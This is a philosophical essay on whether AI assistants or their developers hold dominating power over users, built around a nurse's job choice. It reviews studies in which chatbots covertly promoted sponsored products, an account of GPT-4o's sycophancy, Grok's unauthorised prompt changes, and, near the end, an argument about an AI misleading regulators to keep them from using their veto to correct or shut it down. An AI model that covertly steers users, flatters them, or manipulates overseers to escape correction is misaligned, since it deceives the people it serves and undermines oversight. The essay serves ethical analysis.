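Opinions reported on a scale are easy to change, and people may change their rating without being willing to act on it. The fourth experiment with expert persuaders therefore measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. The researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect.

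Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider putting their name and email address to a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. In two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a conversation on a neutral topic.

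The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions, but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from those who didn't. Getting a sympathetic person to act is evidently different from persuading an opponent, so an experiment on political attitudes is a poor guide to how Ana would respond to advice about a job.

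Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a situation closer to hers. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and then to keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, which most participants didn't know. The sponsored books were no better than the rest, so someone choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

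The researchers also asked participants whether they noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system favoured. The right-hand column gives the average proportion of a participant's answers that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
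| Chatbot that showed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Just listing the sponsored books first made little difference. This suggests that the order in which an assistant presents two job offers, which worried the critics of nudging, matters less than what it says about them. The labels didn't help much. More than half the participants still chose a sponsored book after being warned that the chatbot would promote some of them, and the small drop in the table could be due to chance.

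The chatbot that hid its aim persuaded fewer people than the one that didn't, but people who used it still chose sponsored books much more often than those who used the search engine. Only about one participant in seven noticed any bias, so a company that steered customers this way would have little reason to worry about their suspicions. The experiment used models from five developers, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them. The models covertly promoted randomly chosen books when told to, whatever values their developers had trained into them.

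When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have liked it, or may have had no way of knowing what they would have chosen otherwise.

### From averages to one person

These experiments are good evidence that a company could shift the choices of a large group, as Benn and Lazar feared. They are weaker evidence that it could change the choice of any particular nurse. An average shift of 13 points might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. In the larger of the two petition experiments, about 20 of every 100 people signed because of the conversation, and the other 80 would have done the same without it. The covert chatbot diverted a similar proportion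 of readers. A developer that wanted Ana in particular to work at the clinic could not count on an assistant to steer her there.

The developer probably doesn't dominate her by McCammon's standard, which requires confidence of success. The answer is less clear by Pettit's looser standard, "more or less at will", because an agent that can raise the chance of an outcome by 20 percentage points has some power over it, and domination comes in degrees. But if a one-in-five chance of changing someone's choice were enough for domination, a good salesman would dominate many of his customers.

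The stakes were also low. A person choosing a free ebook may not care much which one she gets, whereas Ana will probably think about her job for days and discuss it with people she trusts. All the participants had agreed to take part and most were paid, so they gave the AI more attention than they might have outside an experiment. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia gives as a reason to doubt that the results would carry over to real campaigns. Knowing this could have made them more resistant than Ana, who expects her assistant to be impartial, or more willing to play along.

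Nearly all the models were following instructions to persuade, so the results show what assistants could do but very little about what they do without such instructions. The third premise concerns an unused capacity, and telling a model to persuade is a reasonable way to measure one, though it would be a serious flaw in a study of ordinary use.

The experiments may understate the capacity that matters most. Participants had their own opinions on the policy issues and could recall facts on the other side. An assistant that lied to Ana about a contract she hadn't read would not need to be eloquent, because she would know nothing that contradicted the lie. So the third premise is more secure for false statements about things Ana won't check than for argument, however persuasive. The premise would be false if she read both contracts closely and rang both employers.

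### Long use, memory and trust

Whether Ana believes a false statement depends on how much she trusts the assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how trust changes over five conversations. In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI and could change their minds. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded students in the fifth.

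When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been consistently right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they never learned the right answer, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one persuaded them no more often. They had not worked out which assistant was reliable. Ana is in much the same position, because she will never find out how the other job would have gone.

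An honest record can also add to an assistant's power to deceive. In the experiment with feedback, assistants that had been right four times were still highly persuasive when they argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that a good record helped AI advisers more than it helped human ones. A benevolent assistant's power to deceive may therefore grow even while it goes unused, since every fair comparison gives Ana another reason to believe the next one. But participants' trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so long use may not add much to it.

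Results from an experiment with five conversations may not hold for a year of daily use. Jones and colleagues say that no earlier work had systematically studied how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language models. In their research with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also leave for future work the question of whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they measured.

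Evidence is also limited on assistants that remember their users. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for the initial view. This added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average, and no version added more than one. The result counts against the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each person. But an assistant with a long memory might know much more than a questionnaire reveals, including what a user fears and which advice she took last time.

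Researchers have started to follow people for longer. *Talk2AI*, a 2026 dataset, contains more than 30,000 conversation turns collected in several waves, with measures of persuasion after each session. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial of AI systems that tried to build relationships with their users. These systems improved people's mood during conversations, but this effect shrank over time, and they brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing. The trial provides evidence about attachment to an AI, which might affect how readily people take its advice.

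There is some evidence that people follow advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), which examines the effects of personalised models over time, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, relationships and careers. This suggests that an assistant's opinion about a job can affect what someone does about it, although the behaviour was self-reported and following good advice is not a sign of having been steered badly.

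### Persuasion in developers' safety tests

AI developers have disagreed about whether to treat persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI classed it as one in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for abilities that could cause severe harm. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities. It said it would instead address the risk through measures such as rules for how its models behave, limits on their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

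Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. Unlike the opinion experiments, the threshold includes behaviour. But it concerns misuse and large-scale harm, so a model could influence a nurse's choice between two jobs and still be far below it.

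Organizations other than developers also test for persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute supported the experiments with debaters and canvassers. It has a policy against sharing transcripts with outsiders, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind could be used to train more persuasive models.

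## Who the dominating party would be

In the persuasion experiments, researchers wrote the instructions and language models wrote the arguments, so it is unclear whose power the results measured. It is also unclear who or what, if anything, could slant Ana's comparison of the hospital and the clinic at will. It might be the assistant, the company that trained it or a single employee of that company. Some philosophers would add that the way a society is organised can dominate people even when nobody in particular does. Ana's complaint, and what would have to change to resolve it, depend on which of these has the power.

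### Agents and awareness

Most republicans hold that only an agent can dominate, where an agent is something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frank Lovett's summary of this view, "to be dominated is to have a master". A flood can take away more of a farmer's options than a landlord could, but the farmer is at the flood's mercy only metaphorically, because a flood has no will that might turn against him.

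In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably, though not always, bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow them. A town council that wants to reduce danger to the public works out what to do as each problem comes up, whereas the lifeguards it hires may have ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. The council would dominate people if it could discriminate against one neighbourhood, and the lifeguards would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Pettit applies his definition of an agent to people and organised groups, but it doesn't rule out machines. Companies clearly qualify as agents, even if Kolodny is right that they cannot be anybody's superior.

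Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power. So a landlord who inherits a box of old keys doesn't dominate a tenant until he learns that one of them opens her flat.

### The assistant

Whether an AI assistant is an agent is partly a matter of degree. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, assesses systems on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain some state of affairs in many different situations. Bacteria have it, since they avoid harmful substances, and so does a chess program that goes after its opponent's queen. A pocket calculator does not.
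- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's intervention and, at a higher level, to learn behaviour and goals that a designer did not supply.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without relying on someone else to carry out the action.
- Planning is the ability to take steps now that will pay off only later.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks a system has it if it holds beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them.

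Dung thinks goal-directedness is the only dimension of agency that a system must have to be an agent. A system that has it may score high on some of the other dimensions and low on the rest. He doesn't mention consciousness in his definitions, so an assistant could count as an agent even if it experiences nothing.

Dung assesses language models that only produce text. He says they have one goal, predicting text accurately, but lack autonomy because they do nothing until someone prompts them, and lack efficacy because a person has to act on what they write. A chatbot that remembers nothing from one conversation to the next also has little ability to plan far ahead. Developers have since given many assistants a memory, access to other software and tasks that take hours. These assistants would score higher on efficacy and planning, though most still wait for someone to give them a task.

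Low efficacy does not prevent domination. A swindler who works only by telephone relies on his victims to send the money, but he can still interfere with their choices by lying to them. An assistant that can only write to Ana could do the same.

The assistant's goals are more important. The goal of predicting text accurately doesn't concern where Ana works. To interfere with her choice at will, an assistant would have to be able to pursue the goal of getting her into a particular job. Instructions can supply such a goal for the length of a conversation, as they did when Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote sponsored books, but that goal came from the researchers. A secretary who types her employer's threatening letters doesn't gain power over the recipients, though she would have some if she could change the letters as she liked. Similarly, an assistant has power of its own over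 Ana only to the extent that it could mislead her without being told to, in pursuit of a goal it already had.

An assistant would also have to know that it could mislead Ana. It would probably say so if she asked, but that would be weak evidence, because it learned to write such sentences from human text. Its behaviour would be better evidence. If an assistant with a reason to favour the clinic left out the repayment clause when Ana hadn't read the contract, but included it when she had, it would be using information about what she knew. That may be all the awareness Pettit requires, since an agent can use such information to interfere at will whether or not it is conscious.

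Applying both conditions to systems in use today gives roughly these results:

| System | Is it an agent? | Is it aware that it could interfere? |
|---|---|---|
| A program that scores loan applications | Probably not, because it calculates a figure and does nothing to bring about any result | No |
| A news feed that learns what keeps people scrolling | In a thin sense, because it pursues one goal as users' tastes change | Probably not, because it can predict clicks without representing anyone's options |
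| An assistant that answers questions and remembers nothing afterwards | In a thin sense, for the length of a conversation | Doubtful |
| An assistant with a memory and other software, working on long tasks | Yes | Possibly, if what it has recorded about a user's knowledge affects what it tells her |

Some writers require less of an AI system before they count it as a dominating party. Jonne Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025) describes domination as a relation between an AI and the person subject to it. In a note to her doctoral thesis at Delft, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), she suggests that an algorithmic system can count as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with. This cannot be enough, since a vending machine does the same. But she writes that calling technology an agent is only shorthand, because nobody can separate what a system does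 from the people who develop and use it, and most of her argument concerns those people.

### The developer

Maas calls the people who develop and deploy an AI system its "shapers" and the people subject to it "the affected". To show that shapers have power over the affected, she uses Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that someone who needs something done that they can't do themselves depends on a person who can, and that this dependence gives that person power over them. A loan applicant, for example, needs approval, which she can't give herself. If the bank uses an algorithm to decide, she depends on the algorithm, and so indirectly on everyone who determined how it works.

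Maas gives three reasons this power is uncontrolled. First, shapers make the important decisions, such as what counts as a fair result, how many errors are acceptable and whether to release the system at all. Second, technical limits make it hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. A system that learns from data may behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and if nobody can explain why it refused a loan, the applicant may not know what to challenge. Third, the structure of society strengthens the shapers and weakens everyone else. Her examples include companies' influence over the rules meant to restrain them. She says OpenAI convinced the European Parliament not to class ChatGPT as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

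The developer of Ana's assistant has the kind of decision-making power that Maas describes, since it influences what a comparison of two jobs includes. Maas's point about technical limits partly weakens her argument. If nobody can explain an assistant's answers, users will find it hard to hold the developer to account, but a developer that can't predict those answers also can't steer Ana at will, so it may have less power over her.

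Maas accepts that no single programmer or manager has much influence over a loan applicant, but says that all of them taken together have power. Republicans who think only agents dominate would ask how these people are organised. A company makes decisions and carries them out, as Pettit's town council does. But the shapers of a loan algorithm may include a software firm, the bank and volunteers who wrote some of the code, who might never have acted together. On this view, the bank could dominate the applicant, but the whole collection of shapers probably could not.

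Two episodes in 2025 show how quickly a developer can change what its assistant tells people. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

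OpenAI had not intended any of this. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour replies that agree with the user. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because people in a small trial had liked it. It expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the update prominently. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with users' messages, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

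The update was not interference in Pettit's sense, because OpenAI had not set out to worsen anyone's choices. The repair is better evidence of the company's power than the mistake, because in one night OpenAI deliberately changed how its assistant responded to a vast number of people, and it could have used the same method for a worse purpose. User feedback contributed to the decision, but the company could choose how much weight to give it.

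The other episode involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok started bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours. xAI said in a statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that there had been an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's internal policies.

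Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that a similar change in February had led Grok to briefly censor sources that said Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation, and that an xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts for public review, according to IT-Online.

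Unlike the GPT-4o update, both changes to Grok were deliberate, at least according to xAI. If one employee can rewrite an assistant's instructions without permission, its users are exposed to that employee's will as well as the company's. Pettit would probably call this domination even if the opportunity were brief, since he thinks a mugger dominates his victim for as long as he has the chance to interfere. People noticed the May change quickly because Grok's replies were so irrelevant. An employee who told an assistant to leave repayment clauses out of its summaries might go unnoticed for much longer.

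Instructions are also a crude way to control a model. In July 2025, xAI removed a directive from Grok's system prompt after the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their prompts. A developer may therefore push users in a general direction without being sure what any one of them will read. Pettit's phrase "more or less at will" allows for this imprecision.

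Developers easily meet the awareness condition. A company that writes its assistant's instructions knows that it could write different ones, and OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that many people depend on a single system for guidance. Oddly, the condition also implies that a developer would gain a power, in Pettit's sense, if safety tests revealed that its assistant could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Users would still be unwise to prefer a developer that hadn't run the tests, since it could run them at any time.

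### Domination without a dominator

In some warehouses, software has replaced human managers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the economist Yanis Varoufakis, describes how these "algo-bosses" assign work and penalise people who fall short of standards the software itself generated. They can cut a worker's paid hours or dismiss her, and she typically has no way to contest the decision. The software may not be an agent aware of its power, but her position is much like that of someone with a tyrannical manager.

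Some theorists conclude that social structures can dominate people by themselves. Labour republicans, who applied the idea of domination to industrial capitalism, pointed out that workers without land or tools could refuse any particular employer but eventually had to work for one. A worker between jobs had no boss to dominate him, but he still wasn't free to go without one, and labour republicans blamed this on how society distributed property.

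Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan connect domination with unequal standing under laws, norms and customs. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates Gädeke's view with a man who has just escaped slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber briefly has power over the slaveholder, but Gädeke would say that he has only an "opportunistic capacity to interfere" and remains the dominated party, because the law still treats him as property. On her view, one person dominates another only when laws or customs support his power, and these can also dominate people who face no individual dominator. A woman may avoid every relationship that would put a man in charge of her and still live in a society where she has no say in what is expected of her. Hasan goes further and denies that individuals, as such, ever dominate.

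Lovett and Pettit would reply that structures only make it possible for agents to dominate, which Hasan calls the facilitation view. On this view, patriarchal marriage law gives a husband the power to dominate his wife but does not itself dominate her. Hasan objects that the view leaves no essential difference between a slaveholder and a bandit, because both have an uncontrolled power to interfere and under it, it hardly matters that only the slaveholder has the law on his side. A defender of the view could accept this, since domination comes in degrees.

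The facilitation view works well for the warehouse. The firm that runs it chose the software and could overrule it, so the workers are at the firm's mercy even if its managers never look at individual cases. But this view leaves out conditions beyond the firm, which the structural view includes. A worker who quits may find the same kind of software at the next warehouse, and a firm that switched it off might lose business to its competitors. No single firm could then free workers from this kind of management, however well it treated its own staff.

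Maas's structural account of AI traces digital domination to a social and economic order that lets companies release new technology fairly freely and generally leaves it to opponents to prove harm. On her account, this affects everyone in a digital society, including people whom the systems treat well. She discusses a Dutch system for allocating childcare benefits that was likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. Maas thinks a native Dutch parent assessed by the same system would also have grounds for complaint, because everyone is exposed to new technology and the people it has not yet harmed are partly just lucky. An account on which only marginalised groups are dominated would miss this.

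Her account is broad enough to include Ana, but it doesn't identify anyone who could interfere with Ana's choice at will. It is most persuasive about services people cannot avoid, such as health care and public benefits, whereas Ana can read her contracts without an assistant. If hospitals accepted job applications only through AI assistants, Ana would be in much the same position as the labour republicans' worker, because she would have to depend on some developer, even though she could choose which one. She would have a complaint about the system as a whole, as well as about the developer she chose.

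### One dominator or two

Suppose that Ana's assistant is benevolent, but its developer cares only about money and the clinic pays the developer for every nurse recruited. Ana's complaint is then against the developer, because it can retrain the assistant or change its instructions.

The assistant would protect Ana if it kept giving fair comparisons whatever the company did. She could be sure of this only if the company were unable to retrain or replace it. But she would then depend on the assistant's will instead of the company's. As an assistant becomes better able to resist its developer, power over users shifts from the developer to the assistant.

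Suppose that nobody is in charge of the assistant. Its developer has gone out of business, and it pays for its own servers by selling advice. If it is an agent and knows what it could do to Ana, it dominates her however kind it is, much as Sparrow's superintelligence would, though only in the matters on which she consults it. Her complaint would still be unusual, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, complaints of domination are always against other people, and here there may be no person who has the power. If the assistant is not an agent, standard republicans would say that nobody dominates her and that she is only running a risk, as she would by relying on an old map. She might blame whoever left the assistant running for carelessness, but not for domination, since they no longer have any power over her.

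An assistant and its developer could also each dominate Ana at the same time. Pettit's definition allows a person to have more than one dominator. An employee, for example, can be dominated by both a manager who can dismiss her and an owner who can dismiss them both. For both to dominate Ana, the assistant would need some power that the developer did not already control. The developer can retrain the assistant or shut it down, but its staff cannot read every conversation, so an assistant with goals of its own might mislead her before anyone noticed. The GPT-4o update showed that a model can behave in unintended ways for several days, although its tendency to flatter users was very different from a plan to deceive them.

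At present the case against developers is much stronger than the case against assistants, because developers are clearly agents and know what they can do. If future assistants also met both conditions, making them perfectly obedient would remove their power over Ana but increase the developer's.

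## Whether an unused power affects agency as well as freedom

Republicans conclude that Ana is less free if the developer has uncontrolled power over her choice between the hospital and the clinic. It doesn't follow that she has less agency, though some people would say that her decision is less her own, so the developer deserves part of the credit or blame for where she works.

### Freedom and autonomy

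Freedom as non-domination is a relation between a person and others. Whether Ana has it depends on what the developer could do to her, so we could assess it before she had decided anything. Autonomy is closer to agency. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) defines it as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, with their own motivations and without external control. A particular decision is autonomous if it came about through the person's own judgement, so we would have to look at how Ana reached hers.

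A person can have either freedom or agency without the other. The enslaved woman with a kindly owner may think hard about whom to marry and choose for reasons she will stand by all her life. She is unfree, but the choice is her own. An addict may have nobody in a position to interfere with him and still drink because he can't stop. As Krook says, forces inside the addict control his life against his will. Krook borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people also have desires about their desires. The addict wants a drink but wishes he didn't.

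Ana might decide in any of these circumstances:

| What happens | Is she less free, on the republican view? | Is the decision less her own? |
|---|---|---|
| She reads both contracts herself and picks the hospital | No | No |
| The assistant compares the offers fairly, though its developer could have slanted the comparison | Yes | Disputed |
| The assistant hides the repayment clause and she picks the clinic | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
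| Nobody has power over her choice, but a panic about debt that she can't shake off drives her to the clinic | No | Yes |

Krook conflates autonomy with non-domination. He describes autonomy as being the author of one's own life, but he also explains it using the republican definition of a free person as someone not subject to another's arbitrary power. If autonomy required that, Ana would lose some of it in the second case, but only because "autonomy" would then mean non-domination.

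*Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, a chapter about people shut out of political decisions, similarly separates domination from usurpation, which is having decisions made for you without your involvement. A subject of Berlin's liberal-minded despot can complain of domination even if he leaves her to run her own life, but she can't complain of usurpation until he makes one of her decisions for her.

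### Frankfurt's intervener

The best reason to think that Ana's decision is entirely her own comes from the debate about free will. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. He calls this the principle of alternate possibilities, and almost all philosophers had accepted it until then.

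Frankfurt begins with a man called Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from terror alone, he is hardly responsible for the act. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to move him. A critic could object that Jones might still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example to rule that out.

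In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide as Black wants, Black will do nothing. Otherwise, Black will make him decide that way, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can predict the decision because, for instance, Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. As it turns out, Jones does what Black wants for his own reasons.

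Jones could not have done anything else, yet he seems to deserve the same praise or blame as if Black had never existed. Black's readiness to step in played no part in what Jones did. Frankfurt concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if it is the only reason he acted. He adds in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place.

Suppose that Ana's assistant is benevolent and believes the clinic would be bad for her. It gives her a fair comparison and would mislead her only if she seemed about to accept the clinic's offer. She reads the comparison, dislikes the repayment clause and chooses the hospital, so the assistant never misleads her. If Jones's action was his own, Ana's decision was her own too. Her case is clearer than his, because Black would certainly have succeeded if he had intervened, while the persuasion experiments suggest that an assistant would often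 fail.

A republican can accept all of this. Frankfurt says that what Jones does "is not up to him", because Black would have made him do it anyway. Pettit could give the same reason for calling Jones unfree. Frankfurt's example therefore separates responsibility from control over what happens. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control.

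Other philosophers doubt that Jones lacked an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes their reply, known as the "flicker of freedom". Black has to watch for some sign of what Jones will decide, and whether Jones gives that sign is up to Jones. He therefore has a slight alternative, and the principle may survive. Ana had a similar one, since she could have typed that she was leaning towards the clinic. But this reply doesn't support the idea that her decision was less her own, because these philosophers can dispute Frankfurt's explanation of why Jones is responsible and still accept that he is.

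More importantly, Black does nothing, so events unfold as if he were not there, whereas the assistant is already advising Ana. Suppose it predicted that a fair comparison would lead her to choose the hospital, and gave her one for that reason. For a nurse likely to react differently, it would have left out the hospital's staff shortages. Its preference for the hospital would then help explain what Ana read, even though every line was true. Klenk would call this manipulation, because the assistant was honest only to get Ana to choose the hospital.

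Frankfurt's example therefore supports calling Ana's decision her own only if the assistant writes the comparison without considering what it will lead her to choose, and watches for signs of a bad choice afterwards. An assistant that checks each time whether honesty will get the result it wants is already using its power, even if it never says anything false.

### An AI that keeps its overseers from intervening

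In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) discusses Frankfurt's example with the roles reversed. Here humans have the unused power, which Clark calls their veto, to change an AI's goal, suspend the AI or shut it down. An AI that regards its goal as settled, and does not expect people to correct its mistakes, will achieve that goal better if they are less likely to use the veto.

Clark argues that this holds even for an AI whose goal is human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but the AI might still gain by managing the few people who hold the veto. On some theories of welfare, an AI that misled 50 regulators to serve 50 million people would count the harm to the regulators as trivial.

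When overseers leave the veto unused, Clark calls it trust if they have an accurate view of the AI's conduct and decide not to intervene, and capture if they hold back because the AI has distorted their information, narrowed their options or made it harder for them to act together. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the overseers were guaranteed a true picture of what the AI did. If the AI could still pursue its goal just as well, it had been relying on trust. If it would do worse, it had been benefiting from its control over what they saw. Clark offers this as a way to classify cases, and accepts that it takes separate evidence to show that a particular system could benefit in this way.

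Frankfurt's example poses a problem for Clark. Black's unused power did not reduce Jones's responsibility, so it is unclear why anyone should mind if the humans never use their veto. They may simply never need it. Clark answers that it matters who caused the power to go unused. Black stays idle because Jones acts for his own reasons, whereas captured overseers stay idle because the AI has arranged it.

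Clark calls this the non-domination answer, but it differs from Pettit's view. A slaveholder's restraint is entirely his own choice, and Pettit still objects to his power. Clark's answer is about how the overseers decided not to intervene. It shows that the decision is less their own, but only because the AI has actually misled or obstructed them. They have also lost freedom, but this is because nothing now checks the AI's power over them. They would have lost that freedom even if the off switch had rusted through and nobody was at fault.

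Clark also notices that a veto people can use at any time, for any reason, is itself uncontrolled power over the AI. Clark leaves open whether domination can wrong an AI, but if it could, republicans would have to object to the veto too.

Clark's distinction is helpful in Ana's case because she has a small veto. She can check a comparison against the contracts or stop using the assistant. If she has stopped checking because the assistant was right every time she checked, she relies on it out of trust. But if it has told her that contracts are too technical for her and that checking is a waste of time, it has caused some of her reliance. That would affect her agency even if all its comparisons were fair.

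### Being someone others must reason with

Pettit ties agency to freedom much more closely than Frankfurt does. In *A Theory of Freedom* (2001), he proposes that people are free to the extent that they are fit to be held responsible. We resent a neighbour who harms us and feel grateful to one who helps, but most of us think it inappropriate to resent the weather. For Pettit, a free person is someone who can properly be the object of such reactions. He thinks this also explains why, when we call an action free, we imply that the agent can recognise it as her own and that nothing like a hypnotic suggestion fully determined it.

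Pettit calls what makes a person fit for responsibility "discursive control". According to a review of *A Theory of Freedom* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this requires both the ability to reason and relationships in which people reach a common view by exchanging reasons and treat one another as worth addressing. A clever servant whose household only gives him orders can reason but lacks these relationships.

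This suggests how the developer's power might reduce Ana's agency without being used. The assistant gives her reasons, but the developer has no obligation to let it. A judge who has to publish the reasons for her rulings owes the parties an explanation, while a king who chooses to explain his rulings is doing the parties a favour and can stop whenever he likes. Ana's position is like that of the parties before the king. She lacks the assurance that the parties before the judge have, whether or not she knows about the developer's power.

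Frankfurt's example is consistent with this, because Jones can be fully responsible for what he does without being fully fit to be held responsible for the choice. On Pettit's definition, a person is fully fit to be held responsible for a choice only if, *whatever* she does, she will fully deserve blame if it is bad and praise if it is good. Jones deserves the praise or blame for what he actually did. But if he had been about to decide otherwise, Black would have made him do the same thing, and he would have deserved neither.

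The same is true of Ana. She deserves the credit for choosing the hospital, but if she had been leaning towards the clinic and the assistant had tricked her out of it, much of the credit for the outcome would have belonged to the assistant.

This answer defends the argument against Frankfurt but makes its conclusion less interesting. The conclusion concerns what would have happened if Ana had been about to choose differently, and her actual decision remains as much her own as before. She has lost the security that republicans already call freedom, and Pettit's theory counts that as a loss of agency too only because it defines freedom as fitness for responsibility.

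The reviewer doubts that definition. Pettit holds that freedom and fitness for responsibility always go together, but the reviewer replies that someone who is badly torn about what he wants may be less free long before we would stop holding him responsible. The reviewer also complains that Pettit assumes his starting point more than he argues for it. Pettit calls it an assumption, to be tested by how well the whole theory works. A reader who isn't persuaded by the theory can say that the developer has reduced Ana's freedom without reducing her agency.

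Even on Pettit's account, Ana would lose little agency while she still had colleagues, friends and employers who had to reason with her. She would lose more if she had to deal with the bank, the hospital and the council through an assistant, because she would then have few relationships in which anyone owed her reasons.

### Steering that nobody can detect

Frankfurt admits that when someone threatens Jones, it may be very hard to tell whether Jones acted from fear or on his earlier decision. Frankfurt sets this aside by supposing that the facts are clear. Ana can't do that, because an honest comparison and a slanted one may look the same to her. Most people whom a chatbot covertly steered towards sponsored ebooks didn't notice. Ana believes she had good reasons for choosing the hospital, but her confidence in them depends on her trust in the assistant. If she can't tell whether someone steered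 her, it may seem that she can't call the decision her own.

Hardly anyone could make a decision without trusting someone, so trust alone can't be the problem. Ana also trusts the hospital's payroll office about her salary and the bus company about its timetable. She would soon notice if her salary were wrong or a bus didn't come, so she would have some evidence about whether those sources were reliable. But she may never get such evidence about the comparison.

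An *unused* power may not make her confidence any less well founded. In a town where half the £20 notes are forgeries too good for a shopkeeper to detect, a shopkeeper who takes a genuine note to be genuine is right only by luck. In another town, someone has plates that could print equally good forgeries, but they are locked in a cellar and nobody has ever used them. The shopkeeper there couldn't detect forgeries either, but there are none, so his confidence is well founded unless someone is likely to start printing.

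Ana's confidence likewise depends on how likely her comparison is to be slanted. Here Carter and Kramer's approach fits better than Pettit's, because a power that nobody will ever use does not make her reasons any less reliable. The argument from undetectability is therefore about the risk of actual steering and how little evidence Ana has of the size of that risk.

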